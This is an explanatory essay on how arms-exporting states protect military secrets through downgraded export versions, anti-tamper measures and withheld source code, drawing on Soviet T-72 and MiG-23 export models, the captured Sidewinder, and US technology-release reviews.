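# Downgraded export versions, anti-tamper protection and withheld source code: selling weapons without giving away their secrets

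## What a sold weapon can give away

A state that exports a weapon gives other people the chance to take it apart. Exporting states limit what those people can learn in three main ways. They sell an export version, often weaker than the model their own forces use. They add anti-tamper protection, which is engineering meant to prevent or delay the extraction of secrets from the weapon. They also withhold the source code, the human-readable form of the weapon's software, and so keep control over later changes. Each of these measures costs money or makes the weapon less attractive to the buyer, so a seller needs a rough idea of what it stands to lose without them. AI companies that offer the public weaker models than they use internally face a comparable choice.

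### Why states export advanced weapons

US defence sales to foreign customers rose from $318.7 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $331.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to State Department figures in Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025*. Of the 2025 total, $226.8 billion was the authorised value of deals that American companies negotiate directly with foreign customers. The rest went through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government buys the arms and passes them on to the customer. These customers get the same contract protections as the American military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

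Exports also make a state's own weapons cheaper by spreading development costs over more units. If a fighter costs $10 billion to develop (an invented figure), that adds $50 million to the cost of each aircraft if 200 are built, but $25 million if 400 are. Foreign orders can pay for factories too. President Trump's executive order of 6 February 2026, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, made it policy to use foreign purchases and capital to expand American production. Analysts at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argue that the order puts commercial aims above the strategic ones that used to come first.

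Those strategic aims include influence over the buyer. A country that cannot make its own spare parts depends on the seller for as long as it flies the aircraft. *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) gives the example of Iran, which lost its source of parts and maintenance for its American-built F-4, F-5 and F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution. India had trouble finding parts for its Soviet aircraft when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow was not trying to apply pressure.

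The seller may also want the buyer to fight alongside it. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon body that runs Foreign Military Sales, gives this reason in the chapter of its manual on what may leave the country, DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*: properly controlled sharing helps to ensure that allies take part in future American operations. The same chapter requires officials to preserve critical US technological advantages. The two aims pull against each other. An ally with a much weaker weapon is less use in a joint operation, and an ally with the full version holds everything the seller would like to keep secret. American officials face this choice often, since the United States sells or provides arms to more than 100 governments and international organisations, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). (GAO is the Government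 Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress.)

### What a rival can learn from the object

Someone who studies a weapon may want to learn how to defeat it, how its makers designed it, or how they manufactured it. Some of these are much harder to learn than others.

A rival usually needs less information to defeat a weapon than to copy it. Developing a countermeasure, a device or tactic that makes the weapon fail, may take only a few facts. For a heat-seeking missile, it could be enough to know which infrared wavelengths the seeker responds to and what confuses it, even if the rival could not build such a missile.

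Learning the design requires reverse engineering, which means working out how a weapon was designed by studying the weapon itself. Engineers dismantle it, trace how the parts work together and find out which of many possible solutions the original designers chose. Knowing the chosen solution can save years, even if the engineers never make an exact copy, because they no longer have to explore the approaches that fail. Saunders and Wiseman add that knowledge gained this way often goes into a new subsystem that only partly resembles the original.

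Copiers can seldom learn how a weapon was manufactured by examining it. A laboratory can measure the shape of a turbine blade and identify its alloy, but it can learn little from the blade about the temperatures, timings and discarded batches that went into making it. Saunders and Wiseman write that composite materials were an early obstacle for copiers, and that some materials in high-performance jet engines were still an obstacle in 2011. In their main case, China assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, reverse-engineered the aircraft and produced its own version, the J-11B, which at the time still flew on imported Russian engines.

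The Pentagon also treats the technical data that a foreign factory would need to build a weapon as a separate product with its own approval, and a buyer of the finished weapon does not receive it. Under Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) rules, officials offer this data, even for study, only when they are prepared to release it for production. They normally refuse if the item is in short supply or if foreign production would hurt American industry.

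Some scholars think manufacturing has become the decisive barrier to copying weapons. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), argue that weapons have become so complex that the best of them are harder to imitate than they used to be, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. They compare Germany's naval race with Britain between 1890 and 1915 with China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters. In War on the Rocks, they explain that very small imperfections can make a whole system fail, or leave an aircraft open to enemy countermeasures, and that finding them all takes years of testing. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated the thesis in the same journal. The thesis is about matching a weapon's performance, and a rival who wants only to jam or evade the weapon can avoid most of these difficulties.

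The Pentagon uses the term "critical program information" for the elements of a US system that give American forces their technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine it. Standard examples are software algorithms and special hardware. These count wherever they are, including in training and maintenance equipment, so a seller needs to protect a missile's test set as well as the missile.

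### Who gets access

The buyer has the easiest access. A state might buy a handful of aircraft just to copy them, and Saunders and Wiseman describe China as notorious for trying this in the 1980s and early 1990s. Sellers have little reason to agree to such small orders. More often, a buyer acquires a large fleet and reverse-engineers parts of it to avoid depending on the seller for spares. Contracts often forbid this, but the seller can do little to enforce the ban once the weapons are abroad.

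A buyer can also let a third state examine a weapon. Some sources claim that in the early 1980s Pakistan let visiting Chinese technicians study its American F-16s. Saunders and Wiseman consider it impossible to establish how much the visitors saw. American officials try to judge this risk before a sale. DSCA's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026), for example, records a finding that Qatar can give the technology in a proposed sale substantially the same protection as the US government does.

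Oversight after delivery is weaker. The State Department investigates breaches of the rules on how buyers may use, transfer and guard American arms, but it relies mainly on the Pentagon to notice them. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025. The Intercept (2025) reported that the State Department had told Congress of only three violations since 2019. These numbers are a poor measure of lost secrets because they also include cases in which a buyer used arms for a forbidden purpose but did not share them.

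Spies can learn a weapon's secrets without the buyer's cooperation, and without going near an exported weapon if they can steal drawings from the manufacturer. The stolen material may be incomplete, however, and blueprints are of limited use to an industry that cannot build from them.

Finally, an enemy can capture the weapon or receive it from a defecting pilot. No contract with the buyer protects against this, and the risk is greatest when the buyer uses the weapon in combat.

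### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The best-known loss of this kind involved the AIM-9 Sidewinder, a missile with no protection against study. It entered American service in 1956 and steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. In 1958 Taiwan's pilots were fighting mainland China over the Taiwan Strait in F-86 Sabres. China's Soviet-made MiG-17s flew higher and faster, so the Sabres often could not get within gun range. The United States responded by rushing Sidewinders to Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. The missile first saw combat on 24 September. Four days later a Sabre hit a MiG-17 with a Sidewinder that lodged in the fuselage without exploding, and the Chinese pilot flew home with it.

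Moscow had to work to get it. According to Shen and Xia (2012), historians who draw here on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, China first ignored the Soviet request and then replied that its own specialists were studying the missile. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of material on a Soviet ballistic missile. When the Sidewinder arrived some months later, someone had reassembled it badly, and the sensing element of its infrared seeker was missing. The Soviets did not know whether the Chinese had lost the part or kept it. In retaliation Khrushchev broke his promise to deliver a teaching model of an atomic bomb by June 1959. (Shen and Xia have the missile coming down unexploded, with no mention of a MiG, so accounts of the recovery differ.)

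The Soviets were able to copy the missile even without that part. Their version, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, about two years after the capture, and a mass-production version followed in 1962. *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (Amusing Planet, 2024), a popular history, describes the homing head as much smaller than Soviet equivalents and the steering as better. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer at the Vympel design bureau, which built the K-13, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". Ron Westrum's history of the Sidewinder attributes the copy instead to plans leaked by Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the Chinese missile.

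The K-13 armed Soviet allies for decades, and North Vietnamese pilots fired it at American aircraft. The captured original was far more useful to the Soviet Union, which already had a capable missile industry, than to China, which had held it first. China received K-13 technology from Moscow in 1962 and completed tests of its own version in 1967, nine years after the capture.

### A simple model of the loss

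The considerations so far fit into one formula:

Expected loss = p × L × max(0, H − T − d)

In this formula, p is the chance that a rival gets access to the weapon, and L is the yearly loss once the rival can use the secret. H is the number of years until the secret is obsolete, T is the number of years the rival needs to exploit an unprotected weapon, and d is the number of years that protection adds to T. For simplicity, time is counted from the day the rival gets access. The rival can then use the secret for H − T − d years. If that number is negative, the secret is obsolete before the rival can use it, and the "max" sets the loss to zero.

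Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.5, L is $100 million, H is 10 years and T is 3 years. Without protection, the rival has seven useful years and the expected loss is 0.5 × $100 million × 7 = $350 million. Protection that adds four years of delay cuts the useful years to three and the expected loss to $150 million, so the seller should pay up to $200 million for it. Each year of delay is worth $50 million until d reaches seven, and any further delay is worth nothing.

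The expected loss depends heavily on T, which differs for each kind of secret. If the rival wants only a countermeasure and needs one year instead of three, the unprotected loss rises to $450 million. A production process that would take 12 years to recreate adds nothing to the expected loss, because the secret matters for only ten years. If the Gillis are right, T for copying a modern fighter is long, so anti-tamper protection against copying is worth less. The main reason to protect the aircraft would then be to hinder countermeasures. For the Sidewinder in Soviet hands, T was about two years and d was zero.

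The formula puts a price on military advantage, which nobody can do with much confidence, and it assumes the yearly loss is constant. It also omits the kind of benefit Sokolovskiy described, where engineers apply what they learn from one missile to later ones, long after the first is obsolete. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) lists a weaker military advantage, a shorter combat life for the weapon and less competitive American industry among the costs of exploitation. A realistic L would have to include all of these.

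Still, the formula shows where each protection acts. Downgrading, which the Soviet Union practised on a large scale, lowers L, because the rival learns about a weaker weapon. If an export version halves L to $50 million, the expected loss without other protection falls from $350 million to $175 million. But downgrading also makes the sale less valuable, because the buyer may pay less, fight less well as an ally or go to another supplier. If these costs exceed the $175 million saved, the seller would have done better to export the full version. When a request involves sensitive technology, one of the questions DSCA requires American officials to consider is whether other countries offer comparable systems.

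Anti-tamper protection raises d and, at least in principle, does not affect the weapon's performance. Its value depends on how long it can delay a well-funded laboratory, and it does nothing against a spy who steals the design from the manufacturer's computers.

Withheld source code also adds delay, because a rival who wants to copy or alter the system has to reconstruct the software from its machine code. Withholding it also leaves the buyer, as with the F-35 fighter, dependent on the seller for changes and updates, much as Iran depended on the United States for spare parts. The formula does not capture this dependence, which gives the seller influence for the whole life of the weapon. The buyer loses some control over its own defence, and may ask for a lower price or look for a supplier who withholds less.

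## Soviet export versions: what was removed and what that hid

The belief that Moscow deliberately sold its customers inferior weapons comes in large part from one book, *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982), by the defector Viktor Suvorov. He described a simplified export version that Soviet officers called the "monkey model". Weaker export versions certainly existed, but Suvorov's explanation of why is harder to confirm.

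### Suvorov's account

As Suvorov tells it, the monkey model was meant for mass production in a long war, and the deception was a bonus. Soviet factories would build the standard weapon in peacetime, then switch to a simplified version that they could make in huge numbers if a war lasted several weeks and used up the front-line stocks. They also built some of the simplified weapons in peacetime to gain experience, and the state sold these to its "brothers" and "friends" as the latest equipment. Western intelligence services that got hold of one, he wrote, formed "a completely false impression of the true combat capabilities of the BMP-1", an infantry fighting vehicle, and made the same mistake about Soviet tanks.

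Suvorov, whose real name is Vladimir Rezun, took part in the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as a junior officer. He later joined military intelligence and worked under diplomatic cover in Geneva until June 1978, when he fled to Britain with his family. John Collins, a defence specialist at the Library of Congress, reviewed the book for Reason in *Paper Tiger or Iron Bear?* He thought Suvorov's career qualified him to write about equipment, tactics and army life, and he found some of the stories consistent with public information. He was more doubtful of uncorroborated claims, since the Soviet army was unlikely to have shown a captain its most secret data. One such claim was that some Soviet missiles carried radioactive waste because there were not enough warheads. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer (1983) found even the description of equipment difficult to take seriously.

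By Collins's standard, Suvorov is a fair witness that officers used the nickname and knew that export weapons lacked some features. He is a weaker witness for the wartime production plan, because few people would have needed to know about it. He also defected before most exports of the T-72, the tank that people now associate most closely with the nickname.

### The T-72 and its export versions

The T-72 went into series production in 1974, with a 125 mm gun, an automatic loader and a crew of three. The basic model served at home and abroad. Soviet designers then improved it for their own army as the T-72A. The T-72M, an export version, had the T-72A's laser rangefinder but kept the basic model's solid steel turret. The later T-72M1 also had the T-72A's turret armour.

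| Version | Users | Soviet production | Turret front | Rangefinder | Estimated turret protection (darts / shaped charges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | Soviet army and export | from 1974 | solid cast steel | optical | 450 mm / 450 mm |
| T-72A | Soviet army | from 1979 (1977 in some accounts) | steel with a filling | laser | 500 mm / 650 mm |
| T-72M | export | by about 1980 | solid cast steel | laser | 450 mm / 450 mm |
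| T-72M1 | export | from 1982 | same as T-72A | laser | no separate estimate |

The protection estimates come from CIA's *Soviet Tank Programs* (1984), a secret memorandum that several American intelligence agencies agreed on. Each number is the thickness of plain steel that would protect equally well. A dart is a long metal rod that a tank gun fires at very high speed, and a shaped charge is an explosive warhead that drives a thin jet of metal through armour. The analysts first saw the tank they called "M-1981/3" at a Soviet parade in November 1981, and it matches the T-72A. They used "T-72M" for any T-72 with a laser rangefinder and the old armour, and believed that the Soviet army also had some.

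By these estimates, the T-72A's turret gave 44 percent more protection than the T-72M's against shaped charges, but only 11 percent more against darts. The missing filling therefore mattered much more against guided missiles than against other tanks.

*Cold War Medium*, an article in the modelling magazine Model Military International, describes the first export tanks as having a one-piece front hull plate instead of the Soviet sandwich of steel, fibreglass and steel. The CIA analysts' description of a layered front on the basic T-72 is more credible, because this was the only modern Soviet tank whose frontal armour they knew in reliable detail.

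According to information from NII Stali, the Soviet institute that worked on tank armour, every T-72M1 that the Soviet Union built for export had the same turret armour as the T-72A. Many websites claim that the T-72M1's turret was weaker, probably because they confuse it with the T-72M. Below the Turret Ring, a blog on armoured vehicles that lists Steven Zaloga's histories of the T-72 among its references, also concludes that the armour was the same. Its writer thinks only the T-72M deserves to be called a monkey model.

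Buyers did go without some smaller items. According to *T-72M*, an entry in the online database Weaponsystems.net, the T-72M for years had no smoke-grenade launchers, side skirts or improved protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it never received a lining against neutron radiation. The Federation of American Scientists also lists the lining as missing from export tanks. The CIA analysts, however, reported in 1984 that the exported T-72 had a radiation lining, though a less effective one than Poland put in its old T-55s. Both accounts may be right, because the T-72A received an additional anti-radiation layer on its turret roof, and some authors may mean this layer when they write that export tanks had no lining.

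The T-72M had much the same sights as the T-72A. It had the same laser rangefinder and the early T-72A's night sight, which the Soviet army replaced only in later production.

### Who received which version

The Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies in Eastern Europe used export versions of Soviet tanks, as did customers such as Iraq, Egypt and Syria. Popular accounts often say that communist allies got the full Soviet versions and only the other customers got monkey models, but for tanks this is mostly wrong. *Below the Turret Ring* lists the export versions in pairs, one for the Pact and one for the Third World, with the same gun, engine, armour and fire control in both. In the T-72M and T-72M1 pairs, only the NBC protection differed. *Model Military International* describes the same two lines, and says the Pact received less NBC protection than the Soviet army while other buyers got almost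 none.

The CIA memorandum supports this. Czechoslovakia and Poland were building the T-72M for the Soviet Union's allies, and by 1983 the same type had apparently gone to India, Iraq, Syria and Yugoslavia. The analysts reported the better-armoured M-1981/3 only in Soviet service. They could not rule out that the Soviet army's basic T-72s had better equipment inside than the identical-looking exports.

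The allied armies lagged behind the Soviet army more because their tanks were old than because export versions lacked parts. In 1984 Poland had about 3,400 medium tanks, including only one battalion of T-72s. More than a fifth were T-34s, a design from the Second World War, as were nearly a third of Bulgaria's tanks. The Soviet forces that would have attacked across Central Europe had more than 11,000 T-64s, T-72s and T-80s in 1983. Moscow did not want this gap. CIA's *The Warsaw Pact Unification and Standardization Program* (1978) described a Soviet programme that seemed intended to bring the allied armies up to the Soviet standard by the mid to late 1980s.

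Warsaw Pact allies received the MiG-23MF fighter, which was close to the Soviet Union's own model, while the first Middle Eastern customers got the less capable MiG-23MS.

### The MiG-23MS and the 3BM17

Moscow considered the standard MiG-23 too advanced for Third World customers, so its designers produced the MiG-23MS for them. They removed the infrared search and track system, which finds other aircraft by their heat without sending out a radar signal, and the ability to fire missiles at targets beyond visual range. They replaced the MiG-23's new radar with a smaller one from the MiG-21 and armed the aircraft with versions of the K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder missile.

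A pilot in a MiG-23MS therefore had to get close enough to see his enemy, in an aircraft that turned poorly. The engine and the swing wing, which moved back for high speed and forward for landing, were the same kind as on Soviet aircraft. The T-72M was largely an older tank, whereas the MS was deliberately designed to combine a new airframe with old electronics.

The restriction did not last. On 5 August 1982, two months after Israel had shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon, the CIA issued *Flogger G Sayqal Airfield, Syria*. "Flogger G" was NATO's name for a later, more capable MiG-23 with a better radar.

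The 3BM17 was a dart made specially for export, for the T-72's gun. At 2,000 metres it could not penetrate as much sloped armour as the Soviet army's 3BM15. Writers on the subject usually describe it as a 3BM15 without the small core of hard, dense tungsten carbide. Removing the core probably reduced penetration only modestly. The CIA analysts found no appreciable difference in penetration between an earlier Soviet dart with such a core and an all-steel one, though they thought a newer dart with a tungsten alloy core penetrated at least 20 percent more. By 1991 the Soviet army used both the 3BM15 and the 3BM17 only for training, but the Soviet Union's Third World customers could buy nothing better, so they lost more from having old ammunition than from the missing core.

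### Secrecy, cheapness or delay

If Moscow mainly wanted to protect secrets, it should have removed the parts that would most help an enemy. The MiG-23MS fits this well, because it lacked the Soviet version's radar, infrared sensor and long-range missiles, which an opposing air force most needed to understand. The T-72M fits less well. Its turret lacked the T-72A's new filling, but in 1982 Soviet factories began to put that filling in an export tank, the T-72M1. This was only about three years after the T-72A went into production, and thousands of Soviet soldiers still depended on that armour.

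The T-64 is better evidence for secrecy. By 1984 Moscow had not exported it, even to its allies, and the CIA analysts still lacked details of the materials inside its turret, although the tank had been in service since the late 1960s. Moscow's caution towards its allies was also reasonable. China obtained a T-72 from Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, in exchange for industrial machinery, according to iiab.live's *T-72 operators and variants*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

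Saving money can explain the reduced NBC protection, which was of little use to a country that did not expect a nuclear war, and perhaps also the 3BM17 round. It does not explain the T-72M, because the tank kept the automatic loader, stabilised gun and laser rangefinder, which designers would have simplified first if they had wanted a tank for hurried wartime production.

The closest thing to Suvorov's wartime tank may have been the T-72 itself. Later histories describe it as a simpler tank that factories could build in large numbers alongside the T-64. Its engine descended directly from the T-34's, and its turret was plain cast steel. The CIA analysts admitted that they did not understand why the Soviets had developed two such different tanks within a few years. If the histories are right, the Soviet army itself used the simplified tank, and it had more than 7,000 of them by the CIA's count.

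Delay explains most of the difference between exported tanks and the newest Soviet models. The Soviet army sent new models first to units that would fight NATO in Central Europe and handed the older tanks down to other regions. Nearly all of the roughly 13,700 tanks in the Soviet Far East were older models than the T-72, so an Iraqi crew with a T-72 had a more modern tank than most Soviet crews there. Those divisions had older tanks because of limited output and cost, not secrecy. Moscow built about 3,000 tanks a year, and a new one cost the equivalent of $1 million to $1.4 million, against $350,000 to modernise a T-55 or T-62.

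Factories added to the delay. The main T-72 plant, at Nizhniy Tagil, was moving on to newer models, and a plant in Chelyabinsk had begun to assemble older ones, probably for export. Moscow had arranged for all the Warsaw Pact countries to supply components for the T-72M, and for Czechoslovakia and Poland to assemble it. The Czechoslovak plant aimed for about 300 tanks a year but fell short because it could not get enough parts. Poland had at least as much trouble. The two countries did not start making the T-72M1 until 1986, seven years after the T-72A, and by then the Soviet army was receiving the better-armoured T-72B.

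In the formula for expected loss, delaying an export shortens H, the number of years until the secret is obsolete. With the earlier invented numbers, a seller that waits four years and then exports the weapon unaltered cuts H from ten years to six. The expected loss falls from $350 million to 0.5 × $100 million × (6 − 3) = $150 million. Downgrading the weapon enough to halve L would reduce the expected loss only to $175 million, and the seller would also have to design and build a separate version. Waiting is therefore attractive to a state whose own army is still short of the new model.

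### What the MiG-23s revealed

After President Anwar Sadat broke with Moscow in the mid-1970s, Egypt passed some of its MiG-23s to the United States and China. American pilots flew MiG-23s in Constant Peg, a secret programme in Nevada that used Soviet-built fighters to train American crews until 1988. They found that the MiG-23 accelerated very quickly but turned badly and was dangerous to fly.

The downgrade hid none of this, because it did not change the wing or engine. An opponent who knew that the MiG-23 turned poorly could try to draw it into a turning fight, whichever radar it carried. The Americans could not learn from an MS how well the Soviet radar, infrared sensor and long-range missiles performed. They had to learn about Soviet radars in other ways, including through the spy Adolf Tolkachev.

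Evidence about China is much weaker. Popular histories connect Egypt's MiG-23s with the Q-6, a swing-wing attack aircraft that China started developing and then abandoned. If the connection is real, China learned enough to attempt a similar design but not to finish it.

Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon also gave the Pentagon valuable information about the MiG-23 and the T-72, according to Warrior Maven's *How the CIA Seized Russian Weapons Systems*. The article adds that American officials valued Soviet weapons generally for evidence of "design criteria, production quality control and research and development philosophy", among other things. A downgraded weapon still reveals much of this, since the same engineers and factories produce both versions.

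### East German equipment after 1990

German reunification in October 1990 gave the West complete weapons, with manuals and trained crews. East Germany had owned nearly 600 T-72s, including 136 T-72M1s, according to iiab.live. Sweden took eight of these tanks in 1991, mainly to evaluate Soviet armour, and used most of them as targets.

Because the T-72M1 had T-72A armour, Western engineers could now test the real Soviet turret of 1979, though 11 years late. The T-72B of 1985 had a new hull front with nine layers, and around 1989 the Soviet army began to add an improved reactive armour, which uses small explosive charges to disrupt an incoming round. East Germany had neither, so the West could learn a lot about most Soviet T-72s but little about the newest ones.

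The West learned more recent secrets from the 24 East German MiG-29 fighters, which the German air force flew for more than a decade. Moscow had somewhat reduced the equipment on this version, made for the Warsaw Pact, but had exported it with one of its best weapons, the R-73, a short-range heat-seeking missile. Pilots could aim the R-73 by looking at a target through a helmet sight, even if the target was well to one side of the aircraft. Western pilots who trained against them found that this gave the MiG-29 a large advantage at close range, although its radar and cockpit displays were less impressive. Germany later led the development of a new missile, the IRIS-T.

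### Iraqi T-72s in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi T-72s did not destroy any American M1 Abrams tanks, even when they hit them. Defenders of Soviet equipment often reply that Iraq had only "monkey models", or downgraded export versions. *Below the Turret Ring* notes that others use the same argument in reverse, to suggest that the Soviet army was formidable only on paper.

Weaker armour explains little of the result. Some of Iraq's T-72s were T-72M1s, which had the Soviet turret. The CIA estimated that the rest had about 50 mm less protection against darts than a T-72A. In 1984 the CIA analysts had worried that American units had too few weapons that could defeat modern Soviet tanks, but by 1991 most American tanks in the Gulf had a 120 mm gun instead of the earlier 105 mm one. American crews destroyed T-72s at 2,000 metres and more, so an extra 50 mm of protection would probably have saved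 few of them.

Ammunition mattered more. Iraq had the 3BM17 and other darts that the Soviet army no longer kept for combat. Robert Scales judged in *Certain Victory*, the US Army's history of the war, that with modern ammunition the T-72's gun could penetrate the front of an Abrams at 1,000 metres. The Federation of American Scientists lists a later Russian dart, the BM-42M, as penetrating 590 to 630 mm of armour at 2,000 metres. With ammunition of that quality, Iraqi crews might well have destroyed some American tanks at short range.

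But they seldom got the chance to fire at short range. The T-72's night sight worked to about 800 metres. American crews had thermal sights, which detect differences in heat, and could find targets much further away through darkness, smoke and blowing sand. Soviet T-72s had night sights similar to the export version's, so the downgrade did not cause this gap. A Soviet battalion with its own T-72As would have seen almost as poorly. In 1984 the CIA analysts still expected the Soviets to try to match the M1's thermal sights.

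Iraqi crews also made serious mistakes. Many piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American darts, and it made the positions easier to see. Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that American technology had such a lopsided effect because such errors exposed Iraqi units to it. He used computer simulations of 73 Easting, a tank battle on 26 February 1991. American losses rose steeply when the modellers corrected the Iraqi mistakes, and also when they took away the thermal sights instead.

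The evidence suggests that sensors and crew skill contributed most to the defeat, followed by old ammunition and then the downgraded armour of the T-72M. This order is rough, and nobody can assign exact shares, because the causes reinforced one another. For example, a better dart would have helped only a crew that could see its target and had survived long enough to fire.

### What downgrading cost Moscow

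Egypt was the most damaging case of a buyer changing supplier. It had been one of Moscow's largest customers, and Sadat complained for years that the Soviets delayed or refused the arms he wanted. After the break he turned to the United States, which sold Egypt F-4 and F-16 fighters. The quality of Soviet exports explains only part of the quarrel, which had other causes such as Sadat's wish for American help in negotiating with Israel. But a customer who resented the weapons he had received had less reason to keep them secret.

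The reputation of Soviet weapons suffered as well. The CIA's *The Falkland Islands and Lebanon Crises* (1982) predicted that the success of French, American and Israeli equipment in that year's two wars would markedly affect what Third World countries bought. Soviet equipment had been on the losing side in Lebanon. Foreign generals could not easily tell how much of the Syrian air force's defeat was due to its aircraft, its training or the Israeli radar planes that directed the battle. Moscow could not blame the aircraft's export equipment without telling every other customer that they had bought inferior weapons too.

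Moscow therefore had to make exceptions. CIA's *Recent Trends in Soviet Arms Transfers* noted that Jordan and Kuwait, both minor buyers, received some relatively advanced weapons. They could bargain because they paid in hard currency or offered the Soviets a chance to expand their presence in an important region. The report also described the world arms market as depressed and competitive. In such a market, strict downgrading would have lost sales that Moscow depended on for influence. CIA's *Soviet Arms* (1985) forecast that Moscow would continue to rely heavily on arms sales to expand its role in the Third World.

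The Gulf War did lasting damage to the T-72's reputation. Soviet engineers had been working on an improved model, the T-72BU. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia brought it into service as the T-90, reportedly in part to distance it from the tanks Iraq had lost.

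## Downgraded export versions since the Cold War

The United States also sells weaker versions of some of its weapons, and it is more open about this than the Soviet Union was. The Pentagon uses the term "differential capability" for planned differences in performance between the American version of a system and its export versions. Some of these differences protect a secret, while others keep a buyer from becoming stronger than a neighbour. The two aims often require different changes to the weapon. A proposed sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia involves both aims.

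### How Washington decides what a buyer gets

Before the United States hands over sensitive equipment, officials carry out a technology release and foreign disclosure review, which GAO described in its June 2026 report. Suppose a foreign government wants a fighter with stealth features, night vision equipment and satellite navigation. It sends the US Air Force a formal letter, or one of its officers raises the idea with American officials at the embassy. The Air Force assigns a specialist, such as a foreign disclosure officer, to check whether the United States has already agreed to share this technology, or something similar, with that country. The search takes from a few days to a year. If the specialist finds a precedent or a standing policy that covers the request, the request goes to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency for final approval.

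About 7,000 cases go through review each year. One official estimated that over 70 percent of them continue existing sales, for example by updating equipment the buyer already has, which would leave fewer than 2,100 that need a closer look. The first sale of a technology to a country matters most, because officials will usually approve later requests based on it.

The imaginary fighter has no precedent, so it goes through specialised reviews. Separate groups of officials examine stealth, night vision, satellite navigation and communications security, including encryption. The stealth group also examines anti-tamper protection. If the sale requires an exception to the rules on classified military information, a committee with members from the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces must also consent. Any one of these groups can stop the request.

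Refused requests are often renegotiated. Officials told GAO that they try to find out what caused the objection and then change the request or the technology until everyone can agree. If the only objection is to a fighter's encrypted radio, they look for another radio. Many American export versions probably come about this way, rather than from a plan to design a "monkey model", and the buyer gets the best combination of parts that every reviewer will accept.

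No one is in overall charge of the system, which officials called "hydra-headed", and no group can order another to change its decision. The foreign disclosure officer may not have the security clearance to hear which engineering changes the reviewers are discussing, so the buyer can wait for months without learning what the problem is.

After Russia's invasion in 2022, some reviews for Ukraine that would normally have taken a year took weeks, and a few took hours. Officials managed this by working overtime and putting other countries' requests aside. Much of the usual delay must therefore be waiting time. The Navy alone estimated it was short of 126 full-time staff for this work. The Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms by May 2026 and expected to finish the rest by November. State Department officials warned that it is hard to speed up the reviews without making them less careful.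 There is no public evidence on whether officials rushing reviews for Ukraine released anything that a slower review would have held back.

### Planning the export version in advance

Changing a weapon after its designers have finished it is awkward. If a secret algorithm runs on the same processor as a radar's ordinary functions, engineers have to separate the two, retest the radar and maintain a second version of the software for decades. If they had expected exports from the start, they could have put the secret functions on a separate module, which the factory would leave out of radars for foreign buyers.

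The Defense Exportability Features programme, which the Pentagon began as a pilot, pays for this kind of forethought. According to the budget document *Defense Exportability Program* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2017), it covers differential capability, anti-tamper protection and measures to make software trustworthy. The candidates for fiscal year 2018 included two long-range radars, an air-to-ground missile and a decoy that aircraft launch to confuse air defences. Contractors first study what an export version of each system would need and cost, and in some cases they go on to design the features. The programme had only about $3 million a year for at least eight systems.

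According to the document, leaving the export version until later costs more, delays delivery and raises the risk of losing sensitive technology. The higher risk comes from ad hoc sales late in production. By then the factory is making a weapon whose designers assumed that only American crews would have it, and officials under pressure to deliver must find and deal with every sensitive part.

Tina Kaidanow, a former acting assistant secretary of state, made a similar case in *Designing for Export* (2020), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She asked for dedicated funding and wondered why companies find it easier to seek permission to export a high-end system than to design and market a simpler one.

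Neither source gives a figure for the savings, and the Pentagon document was a request for money. Some weapons also never find a foreign buyer, so planning ahead for their export can be a waste. In a hypothetical case, early planning costs $20 million whether or not a foreign buyer appears, while late redesign costs $80 million only if one does. Early planning is then cheaper on average if the chance of an export order is above 25 percent. The extra risk to secrets in a late redesign would lower that threshold.

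Congress requires contractors to pay half the cost of designing export features for systems that the Pentagon selects, unless the Secretary of Defense sets another share for good cause (10 U.S.C. § 4067, *Technology protection features activities*). This seems fair, since the company will profit from the foreign sales. But the Secretary may also let the company count its share as an allowable research cost, which it can recover through what it charges on other government contracts. The company may end up paying much less than half.

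The law originally covered only work during a system's research and development. Congress removed that limit in 2024, which makes sense because many of the weapons that foreign governments want are already in production. A separate 2023 provision gives the Pentagon until 22 December 2026 to revise its guidance so that the protection plan for each new weapon also determines whether the weapon can be exported.

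### What Washington removes and what it leaves in

The best-known American downgrade is in the armour of the M1 Abrams tank. In 1988 the US Army began adding depleted uranium, a metal about 1.7 times as dense as lead, to the armour of its own Abrams tanks. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq and Australia bought the tank without it. The 31 the United States gave Ukraine in 2023 did not have it either.

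Washington did, however, send Ukraine depleted-uranium ammunition for those tanks, so it was willing to hand over the metal itself. It probably withheld the armour because the arrangement of the layers would help an enemy design a round to penetrate it, and American crews will depend on that armour for years. Russian troops who captured Abrams tanks in Ukraine in 2024 could not learn the arrangement from them. The Soviet Union put the T-72A's turret armour into an export tank after about three years, whereas the United States has withheld its uranium armour for more than 35. Some buyers may not mind, because depleted uranium is toxic, slightly radioactive and unpopular with voters.

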